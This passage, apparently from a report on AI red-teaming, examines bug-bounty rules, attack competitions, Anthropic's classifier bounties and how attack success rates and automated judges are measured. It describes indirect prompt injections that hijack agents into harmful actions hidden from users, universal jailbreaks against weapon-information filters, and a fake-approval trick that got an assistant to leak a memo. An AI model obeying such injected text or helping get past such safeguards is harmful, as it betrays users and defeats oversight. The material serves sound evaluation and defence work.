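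Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving vendors in their sample, drawn from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave considerable attention to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model misjudge them), but each of these threats accounted for less than a tenth of the incidents. In the 260 academic security articles the study covers, attacks on models were likewise far more prominent than harmful content.

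Researchers had also studied many of these attacks long before vendors accepted reports of them. The first academic paper on model extraction appeared in 2016, but no vendor explicitly put it in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for flaws in LLMs.

The study acknowledges that the incident comparison is its weakest part. The database relies heavily on news reports, and a chatbot's offensive remark is much more newsworthy than the theft of a model, which the victim may never notice. The articles came from four security conferences, where papers on discrimination are unlikely to appear. The mismatch between policies and incidents is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

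The sample also excludes companies like the bank, which only add a chatbot to their existing service. An outsider who finds the letter may not know whether to tell the bank or the company that supplies its model. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward relevant reports to the supplier or name the supplier publicly and link to its policy.

### OpenAI's 50% rule

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing bounty for security flaws. The new programme covers abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) lists attacks in which text hijacks someone else's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the person's data. It also lists agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. According to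 ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, researchers may attack only test accounts they own, and a valid flaw must be one that OpenAI can address through clear steps.

To qualify, a hijacking must work at least 50% of the time. The letter that the bank's testers found, which worked 14% of the time, would not qualify, and neither would an attack that works once in 20 tries. Yet someone who makes 60 independent attempts with the weaker attack has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of succeeding at least once. An attacker can also try many people once each. Hidden text in an email to a thousand people whose agents read their mail will hijack about fifty of them.

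The rule does save reviewers' time. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, so a reviewer can confirm it in minutes. To confirm the weaker attack with similar confidence, the reviewer needs about as many tries as the attacker does, and many reports of rare failures will turn out to be mistakes. OpenAI's full rules also seem to be less strict than the announcement. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a provision that accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result isn't a fluke.

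It would make more sense for OpenAI to require good evidence of an attack's success rate, whatever it is, than to require a rate of at least 50%. The essay also calls that threshold far too high, but it suggests that a single success might be enough, and a reviewer can't distinguish a single success from a mistake or a made-up result. If a researcher submits logs of 100 attempts with five successes, the rate is probably between 2% and 11%, and OpenAI could set the reward by that rate and the harm. Without a required number of attempts, the 50% rule is also easy to pass by luck. An attack that works 25% of the time has about a one in four chance of succeeding at least twice in four tries.

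When the essay was written, OpenAI had rewarded six reports, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250. The essay dates the programme to July 2025, eight months before the public announcement, so the programme may have begun privately. The essay's author thinks the number of rewarded reports is low most likely because OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but adds that too few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected or why.

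### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks. Its examples are mild: making a model use rude language or repeat information that anyone can find with a search engine. Google took a similar position when it launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. It pays when injected text makes its AI take a harmful action or leak a user's data, but not for prohibited content alone. It asks people to report such content through each product's feedback function, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek reported that the programme excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, but that description is too broad because Google pays for some prompt injections.

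Piao and colleagues collected the reasons vendors give for exclusions. Eight vendors said that the reporter must demonstrate real impact, and seven said that the supposed flaw is expected behaviour. Five cited failures that nobody can reproduce consistently, four considered the risk low enough to accept, and two, including OpenAI, said that they cannot fix such problems directly. Google says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible.

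Google's first reason works for a rude joke, which harms nobody except perhaps the person who asked for it, but not for instructions for making a weapon, whose victims are outside the session. The second is a reason not to promise a repair, but a company may still want to know how easily people can get past its safeguards. The critics also don't address a practical problem. If every rewording of a jailbreak counts as a new flaw, a company could pay for thousands of reports and be no safer.

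According to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the companies' programmes are too narrow and should reward reports of almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm, including jailbreaks that produce dangerous information. The essay also proposes rewarding reports of hallucinations once they become so rare that companies' own tests no longer find new ones. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track content problems and share the data with outside researchers, but don't ask them to reward reports of these problems. They also point out that the vendors' reasoning implies companies are shipping products they admit they can never fully repair.

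Some companies do pay for the dangerous cases, in restricted programmes. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would get one of its products to answer five questions about biological weapons. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for new methods that get detailed answers to its own set of biological questions. According to the essay, both companies select participants and require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. These precautions are reasonable with such material, but they keep the public from learning how many people tried.

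### A form for everything else

Suppose a customer notices that the bank's assistant gives worse answers to people who write in dialect. The behaviour comes partly from the rented model, other companies' assistants probably share it, and few bounties would pay for it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, propose a reporting system for such cases that covers every type of AI flaw.

Longpre and colleagues began by comparing 12 existing systems for reporting flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several public databases. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and only three of the systems let people report anonymously. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know which reporting channels existed, and people who had found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each company. Longpre and colleagues then consulted 49 experts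 from 32 organisations and had some of them file reports on real flaws they had found. People filing reports wanted a short form, while those receiving them wanted more detail.

FLARE-AI opens with a few questions, and the answers determine which others appear. Six fields are required. It produces a standard report that the reporter can download or send in one step to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases. Someone reporting the dialect problem could send the bank and its supplier the same description on the same day.

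FLARE-AI routes reports to recipients but doesn't oblige them to fix anything. It also offers no payment for finding flaws, so it will mostly collect those that people come across anyway or find during other research. Like a bounty, it can't show how many people looked and found nothing.

### Competitions that count attempts

Public competitions for attacking AI systems became well known with the 2023 exercise at DEF CON, where volunteers attacked chat models. Later competitions have also targeted agents that can use tools. The security company Gray Swan ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes and support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated settings. An automatic judge scored the attempts,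 and participants could appeal to human experts. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including repeated successes against every model.

These totals give a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt. The paper reports 12.7% because it divides by user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. The rate per session was 27.1% for indirect prompt injections, like the bank's letter, and 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. A comparison between the 12.7% and another competition's rate per attempt would be off by a factor of almost four.

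A smaller competition followed, also on Gray Swan's platform. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack succeeded only if the agent performed the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also gave the user no sign of it in its reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. Employees of several companies with models in the competition, including Anthropic, co-wrote the paper, but participants saw the models only under random names.

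Success rates also depend on who takes part and how they spend their time. Participants chose their own targets, and a few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, so the ranking probably reflects real differences, though the rates are harder to interpret. Unlike a typical real attacker, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so the paper calls its rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. But the rates are averages that include beginners and early failures, so someone who arrives with an attack that already works will do much better than 0.5%.

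Several successful attacks may also exploit the same flaw, and an attack that succeeds once may not work again. One participant wrote a cluster of 63 successful attacks with almost identical wording, and attacks of that type worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks, many failed on the same model, though at least half of those against the Claude and GPT models worked again. The competition counted an attack after one success, so it accepted some that would have failed OpenAI's 50% rule.

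The most useful result for the bank may be that attacks that beat one model can also beat others. The organisers tried 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, and the success rate on each was between 44% and 81%. An attack developed against a well-defended model may therefore work on the bank's assistant too, even if nobody has attacked the bank.

### Anthropic's two trials

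Early in 2025, Anthropic published the results of two open calls that tested the same type of defence, classifiers that filter the text going into and coming out of a model. In both trials, participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions. The details in the table come from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), *Constitutional Classifiers*, and Anthropic's web page on the same work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

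| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | From an automatic grader during the challenge |
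| Paid out | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Result | No report answered all ten questions | Four participants answered all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

The two trials tested different systems, which may partly explain why the defence held in the first and failed in the second. The bounty version was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product. A filter that refuses so much will also block more attacks. Anthropic later built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals, and the public challenge presumably used something closer to that. Participants in the second trial also got feedback from an automatic grader, whereas a real criminal would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they were right.

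Chance could also explain part of the difference. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, 4,720 hours would produce none about 28% of the time, so the universal jailbreak results alone are compatible with the two systems being equally strong. Chance is harder to credit when the other three participants who cleared all eight questions are included. At four successes per 3,700 hours, the probability of none in the bounty would be below 1%, though the bounty required a single method for all the questions and these three participants didn't have one. Both calculations assume that successes arrive independently and at a steady rate, which is doubtful because all four came in the last two days of the challenge. If Anthropic had closed the challenge after five days, it would have reported that no one cleared all eight questions.

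The bounty's result also depends on what counts as a successful jailbreak. Willison was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted, since a method that worked on some of the questions would already reveal a worrying gap. Nine of the 113 reports described a method that got answers to more than six of the ten questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Sharma and colleagues reply that many of these answers scored well by exploiting the grading and were less useful than their scores suggest. When they required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no reported method got answers to more than five questions.

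One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but the filter had worked. A programming error in the application around it was letting some text through after the filter had flagged it.

Anthropic has continued to run bounties on newer versions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) define "high-risk vulnerabilities" as attacks that answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail. Participants found 13 in 695,000 attempts on an older version of the defence, and one in 198,000 attempts (about 1,736 hours) on the production version. This is probably a large improvement, although if the new version had the same rate as the old one, 198,000 attempts would still produce one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time.

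According to a footnote in the same paper, bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on a version between those two without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty then found several, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What silence means

Suppose the bank opens a bounty on its assistant and receives no valid report in six months. The assistant may be sound, or nobody with the right skills may have looked at it because other companies pay more. Someone may have found a letter that works 14% of the time but not reported it because the rules required 50%. Someone else may have submitted a report that a tired reviewer closed as "Informative", or may have kept the discovery and used it.

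The likelihood ratio shows how much these possibilities weaken the evidence. The team in Kaur's example had a 90% chance of success against a risky assistant and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. When it tried and failed, the probability of risk fell from 50% to 10%. Suppose instead that the bank knows only that there was a 30% chance that anyone of that calibre tried. The chance of a report is then 27% if the assistant is risky and 3% if it is acceptable. The absence of a report has a likelihood ratio of 0.73/0.97, or 0.75, so the probability of risk falls only from 50% to 43%. If half of all successful attackers would be excluded by the rules or would stay quiet, the probability falls only to 47%. If nobody tried, the absence of a report provides no evidence, and the probability stays at 50%.

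The amount a company has paid in bounties doesn't show how many flaws its AI products have either. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* reports that the company had paid over $430,000 for AI flaws by October 2025. Its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports more than $17 million in payments across all its bounties in 2025 alone, so AI flaws were evidently a small part of the total. That could be because Google's AI products have few flaws, because few people searched them, or because the rules excluded most of what people found.

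Competition organisers know how many people took part and how many attempts failed, so they can rule out the possibility that nobody tried, and a reader can work out an upper bound on the success rate. In Anthropic's invited bounty, which also recorded effort, participants found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, so their rate was probably below one per 1,600 hours. A competition with several models also contains a rough positive control. In the smaller Gray Swan competition, participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 of the main scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13. The other 24 scenarios are evidence in Opus's favour, because the same crowd beat Gemini in them.

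But a competition tests a fixed model in an invented setting, for prizes that may be much smaller than the profit from a real theft. None of the simulated agents had the bank's refund rules or fraud team. The bank could get some of the benefits of both formats by giving each bounty hunter a test account on a copy of its assistant and logging what they do. It would then know whether six months without a report followed 40 attempts or 40,000. It could also plant a flaw in the copy, pay whoever reports it, and record how long the flaw takes to find.

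## Controlled experiments on red-teaming methods

In a controlled experiment, researchers decide in advance most of what they will try, whereas pentesters, bounty hunters and competition entrants decide as they go. The researchers choose a fixed set of harmful requests or a fixed attack procedure, run it many times, and state who or what will judge the responses. Then they change one thing, such as the model or the attack, and compare the results. They also publish the method so that others can repeat the experiment and criticize it.

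Controlled experiments produce attack success rates, which a two-week pentest by one team can rarely provide. But they usually test a model without the surrounding application, so the rates don't show whether a letter from a shop could cause a bank's LLM application to make a payment.

### From attempts to a rate

Most experiments report an attack success rate. Researchers produce one roughly as follows:

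1. They list goals, each describing something the model should refuse to do.
2. They make one or more attempts at each goal, using an attack method that rewords the request or adds to it.
3. The judge marks each response as a success or a failure for the attacker.
4. They combine the marks for each goal, for example by counting a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeded.
5. They divide the number of goals achieved by the number of goals.

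*Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that the attack success rate is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. A model that refuses 99 attempts at a goal but complies with the hundredth may be counted as having failed on that goal.

Suppose researchers test the bank's assistant on 100 goals, each a different kind of undeserved refund. An attempt works 10% of the time for 20 of the goals and never works for the other 80. The success rate they should expect to report depends heavily on how they count.

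| Attempts per goal | Judge | Goals | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect | All 100 | 2% |
| 10, any success counts | Perfect | All 100 | 13% |
| 50, any success counts | Perfect | All 100 | 20% |
| 1 | Catches 90% of successes, wrongly flags 5% of failures | All 100 | 7% |
| 10, any success counts | The same flawed judge | All 100 | 47% |
| 1 | Perfect | Only the 20 weak ones | 10% |

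The assistant is the same in every row. The 47% is so high because the judge gets ten chances per goal to raise a false alarm, so about 32 of the 80 impossible refunds count as achieved. (This assumes that the judge errs independently each time. If it keeps misreading the same kind of reply, the inflation is smaller.)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* identifies a real case of the same problem. The inventors of the Generation Exploitation attack reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests, versus 31% for an older method. They collected one response per request for the older method but 392 for the new attack, under 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the 89% may be due more to repetition than to the attack.

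The paper tests this by rerunning the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all settings, while the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the amount of randomness. The paper also reports a test using 160 requests from Chu and colleagues, who had compared 17 jailbreak methods. Each request was sent 50 times to the smaller Llama 2 model with the randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests produced at least one response that counted as a success. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and many had scored below 60%. The two tests used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an elaborate attack should at least do better than repeating the request.

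Revising an attack after each failure raises its success rate faster than repeating it does. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an automated tool that revises its attack after each round. Against agents that handle customer records, about 37% of attacks succeeded in the first round, over 85% within three rounds and nearly all within ten. Independent retries, each with a 37% chance of success, would have reached only 75% by the third round. Any of the three measured figures could be reported as the tool's success rate.

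### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper by researchers at Microsoft, treats a success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a drug trial. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one is unfair, however many patients take part. Similarly, a larger sample would not make the comparison between 392 responses and one fair.

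According to the paper, two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. Researchers therefore need to define what counts as success, which goals they care about, and what knowledge and resources the attacker has, including the number of attempts. The second, measurement validity, is that each test measures what it is supposed to measure. A test's prompts or judge can make it less valid.

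Chu and colleagues meant each of their 160 requests to violate an AI company's usage policy. Yet one request in the adult-content category is for tips on using dating apps, which a model can acceptably provide. The paper compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's actual policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks succeeded on more than 80% of this category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many of those successes may have been acceptable answers to acceptable requests.

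The effect of the judge follows from a short formula. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The expected rate is

*t*α + *f*(1 − α)

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look worse, because it makes different mistakes on each. Suppose that half the attacks on each system succeed and that the judge labels 80% of the responses from each correctly. On the first system, it detects 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, it detects 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. A similar problem occurred in one set of experiments with Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023. The model had a distinctive way of responding safely that two judges often mistook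 for harmful behaviour, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

Kaur argues that a model's harm rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling as well as on the model, although people talk about it as if it were a property of the model alone.

The Microsoft paper's argument applies only to comparisons, such as the bank's claim that its new version is safer than the old one, or a vendor's claim that its filter halves the attack success rate. The paper explicitly allows for red teaming as an "existence proof", where one undeserved refund is enough to show that the failure is possible.

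### How often judges are wrong

Reading thousands of responses is slow, so most researchers leave the judging to software. The simplest kind searches for refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a successful attack. Other researchers use a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, or give a general-purpose language model written criteria for judging the responses.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave none, and most of the rest took theirs from earlier work or relied on whatever the judging model had learned. The researchers then applied eight judges from these papers to the same set of responses, which they generated by using two attacks with the 520 AdvBench requests on two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The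 first author also labelled all 1,040 responses for one of the attacks by hand and found 48 successes.

The judges agreed on most responses because most were obvious refusals. All eight rejected the same 918 responses and accepted the same 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 real successes. The table shows the mistakes four of the judges made.

| Judge | Real successes missed, of 48 | Failures wrongly counted as successes |
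|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 35 | 45 |

Only 13 of the 58 responses the moderation filter flagged were real successes. The overall success rate it gives, calculated from these counts, is 5.6%, close to the human figure of 4.6%, because its false positives nearly offset the successes it missed. HarmBench's classifier agreed with the human on 97% of responses but still missed almost half the successes. This can happen because, when successes are rare, a judge can be right most of the time by rejecting nearly everything.

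The choice of judge also affected which model looked safer. The human labels showed little difference, with attacks succeeding on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% to Llama 3. HarmBench's classifier put Llama 2 at 4.4% and Llama 3 at 1.9%, largely because it missed fake news and fake reviews that Llama 3 had written. The moderation filter gave 3.5% and 7.7%. It sees only the response and not the request, and it flagged many of Llama 3's refusals because they mentioned bombs. A company could honestly report either ranking. (The first difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but many reports would not make the correction.)

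Some of these disagreements are about values, not errors. For weapons and hacking, Wan and colleagues counted a response as a success if it gave steps, even steps that wouldn't work. For fake news, they required that the response could plausibly cause harm. Someone else could use different criteria, and because only one person labelled the responses, we can't tell how often a second labeller would have agreed. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When one judge scored the responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did.

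Better judges exist. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six on two sets of responses labelled by people. The best, JADES, breaks a forbidden question into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 responses in the first set and 95.2% of the 330 in the second, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of failed jailbreaks as successes. JADES may have had an advantage on the first set, which its inventors built, but it also came first on the second, which the inventors of a rival judge built.

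JailbreakBench's judge, which asks a model for one overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, but a judge that labelled every response a failure would have scored 78%. Going by Mu's figures, JailbreakBench's judge flagged about 85 responses as successes, and about 30 of those were failures. Three people labelled each response in the first set, and their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Some apparent errors are therefore probably cases on which people disagree.

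A judge can also be too lenient. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested judges on 596 responses with human labels. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the real successes, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were real successes. Three general-purpose models were right about 81% to 94% of the responses they flagged, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the real successes. When Gao added harmless framing around harmful text without changing the text itself, the general-purpose models reversed their verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. If the bank used such a judge, it might well pass a model that apologised before leaking a customer's statement.

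Gao recommends that researchers publish a judge's error rates and correct the success rate for the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. Precision alone isn't enough, because it doesn't account for successes the judge missed and it changes with the true success rate. The flawed judge in the bank's table would have a precision of 95% if half of all attempts succeeded, but only 27% if 2% did. A precision measured on one set of responses can therefore be badly wrong for another.

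The formula for the expected rate offers a better correction when it is solved for α:

α = (reported rate − *f*)/(*t* − *f*)

If the judge flags 90% of successful attacks (*t*) and 5% of failed ones (*f*), a reported success rate of 6.7% corrects to the true rate of 2%. But estimating *f* as 4% would give 3.1%, and estimating it as 6% would give 0.8%. To estimate an *f* of 5% to within one percentage point, the researchers would need to label about 1,800 failed attacks by hand. When attacks rarely succeed, it may take less work for a person to read every response that any judge flags, plus a sample of the rest.

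A report can rely much more safely on a large difference between attacks than on one of two or three percentage points. Wan and colleagues' second attack alters the model's internal workings so that it stops refusing, and all eight judges rated it more effective than the first, by 58 to 91 points.

### What the instructions change

Attackers need to be told what to look for, even if a perfect judge scores their results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined how much those instructions matter in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated) and found that the instructions differed along thirteen dimensions, including length, the harm they named and the rules they imposed. One exercise told people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories.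 Instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. People typically received an objective and a list of things not to do, while AI attackers were often told that no ethical limits applied.

The researchers took five sets of instructions from real exercises by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for each of three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of precision, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one asked for loss of life, and the narrowest also asked for instructions to make a particular poison.

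The same small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks for each version and refined them with a standard procedure. The researchers ran these against five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Some responses failed for technical reasons, leaving 20,812. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each response from 1 to 10, and 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
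|---|---|
| Precision about the harm | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of harmful behaviour | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of precision varied by type of harm. As the instructions became narrower, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. The narrowest instructions did best only for psychological harm, at 22.7%. One likely reason is that developers train models hardest against the most notorious dangers. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and the narrowest ones 5.3%, presumably because naming a specific poison triggered refusals.

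Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows, that long ones supply useful context, and that medium ones do neither. This explanation is a guess, and it is also unclear whether short or long instructions work better. Long instructions had the higher raw rate, but short ones ranked higher once the statistical model adjusted for the target, the kind of harm and the original set of instructions.

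The results for precision are the most trustworthy because the researchers varied it deliberately. They did not vary examples or definitions, which came with the original instructions. The averages imply that two of the five originals had examples and two had definitions. The gap between 21.7% and 14.4% therefore compares two sets of instructions with three others that also differed in tone, rules and much else. The averages are precise because they cover thousands of responses, but they don't isolate the effect of the examples from those other differences. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this, and a test that added examples to instructions without them would easily settle the question.

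In the statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm shifts the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target model shifts them by 1.31. Increases of that size would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the harm a company asks about matters nearly as much as the model it tests. That may be too strong, because all five targets were freely downloadable models and three came from one family. A wider range of models would probably have differed more. Success rates were lower throughout when the researchers attacked a leading commercial model, which they don't name, but the main patterns held. They also held when that model replaced GLM-4.7-Flash as the attacker.

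Every attacker in the experiment was a language model following instructions originally written for people. Human testers may react differently. For example, an experienced pentester who gets a vague brief will probably ask the client what it means.

Whatever the exact percentages, the instructions given to testers partly determine which harms they find. If the bank asks for undeserved refunds, the testers will look for those, and their report may contain nothing about customers who write in dialect because nobody asked them to look into that. If the bank asks for refunds obtained through one route that its developers have already defended, it may get few findings and a flattering report. Feffer and colleagues argue that a success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions behind it, and that companies that can't publish the exact wording should at least describe it. The bank's report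 should therefore include the instructions its testers received.

### People and automated tools

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analyses 13 months of records from Crucible, a website where people practise attacking language models. The site set 30 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret text. It could check automatically whether someone had the right text, so the results don't depend on a fallible judge. The 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts. Only 2% of these succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried.

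Users who ran automated attacks at some point in a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. In one automated session, a program's first 613 requests to a chatbot with a database failed, and the 614th made the chatbot print a protected table. The reply opened with a refusal, so a judge that searched for refusal phrases would have scored the attack as a failure.

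Users chose their own method, so the 22-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of automation. People who write programs to attack a chatbot are probably more skilled and determined than people who type three messages and leave. Mulla and colleagues added to this bias by initially labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so nearly everyone who gave up quickly counted as manual. They also counted users who combined the two approaches as automated. These users solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for users who relied on automation alone.

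Automated attackers also had the advantage of many more attempts. The paper reports averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. The first figure can't apply to all 868 sessions classed as automated, since they would then contain more attempts than the whole dataset. The totals leave room for about 70 per automated session, still roughly nine times the manual average. Successful manual attacks were quicker, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones. But this comparison is skewed as well, because people solve easy challenges with a few typed messages before anyone writes a program. On the challenge with the most users, manual attackers did slightly better, at 33% compared with 27%. The authors work at Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and sells tools for automated testing.

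A fair experiment would assign testers at random to manual or automated work and give both groups the same hours. Its designers would also have to decide what else to hold equal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that open competitions attract many beginners, whose failures lower the human average, and that a program can make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person. An attack with a low success rate per attempt may therefore still be quick and inexpensive. The most useful measure for the bank is probably the cost per distinct flaw, which none of these figures provides. The same paper shows that defences that had passed fixed tests failed against attackers who adapted to them, so the attacker in the experiment, whether a person or a program, should be free to adapt to the defence.

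Automated red-teaming tools also need testing. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, collected ten real, open-source agent applications and defined 46 attacks for automated red-teaming services to attempt. For example, a doctored invoice might induce a banking assistant to pay the attacker, or an agent that manages a shop might issue an unauthorised refund. The researchers replaced outside services with imitations, such as a simulated mail system, and restored each application to the same state between runs. A separate program inspects what happened to decide whether an attack worked. For the refund, it checks the shop's records for a new refund, regardless of what the agent or the testing service reports.

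Only two case studies have been published so far, both of a service called Promptfoo. It failed to get a password-like key out of a coding assistant in ten messages, but it got an office assistant to reveal a confidential memo in five, after claiming to have a manager's approval that the assistant didn't check. Two runs are too few to establish how good Promptfoo is, and no results have been published for the banking assistant or the shop.

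The failed run is as ambiguous as any other clean result, but a shared benchmark can help resolve the ambiguity. If a second service got the key from the same assistant, that would show that Promptfoo had missed something. Before the bank buys an automated scan, it could ask how the scanner performs on an application that has a refund tool and that someone else has already attacked successfully.

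### How researchers choose harms

Interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues help explain why experiments test some harms so much more than others. The 22 practitioners interviewed built sets of attack prompts by writing them from scratch, adapting existing collections, or deriving them from real conversations with chatbots. Some wanted to study jailbreaks that people were already using, while others had noticed a technical or regulatory gap. Their academic backgrounds influenced whether they saw the job as exploration or classification.

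Reusing a collection of prompts is convenient and makes results easier to compare, but it passes on its authors' priorities. In Wan and colleagues' review, 53 of the 76 papers reused an existing list of risks, and only four proposed their own. Most collections come from institutions in wealthy countries and are in English. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English than to speakers of Standard American English. A collection written entirely in standard English can't reveal this difference, however many prompts it contains, and would also miss the bank's worse treatment of customers who write in dialect.

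The interviews suggest that practitioners tend to overlook who is using the system, in what setting, and over how long a conversation. A single prompt is much easier to store and score than a twenty-message conversation in which a customer becomes steadily more anxious and the assistant reassures them each time. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend that researchers base their tests on the context of use and involve experts in the relevant field when they define harm. For the bank, that expert might be someone who advises people in debt.

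These choices can also affect commercial testing. If a scanner draws on an academic collection, a bank that buys a scan may be relying on an academic researcher's decision about what counts as harm.

### What each side could borrow

Commercial testers could adopt several of these practices with little extra work. The firm can agree the goals and the number of attempts in advance. It can also log every attempt, so that the bank can later recalculate the rate per attempt or per goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* warns that most problems of comparison cannot be fixed afterwards without such detailed records.

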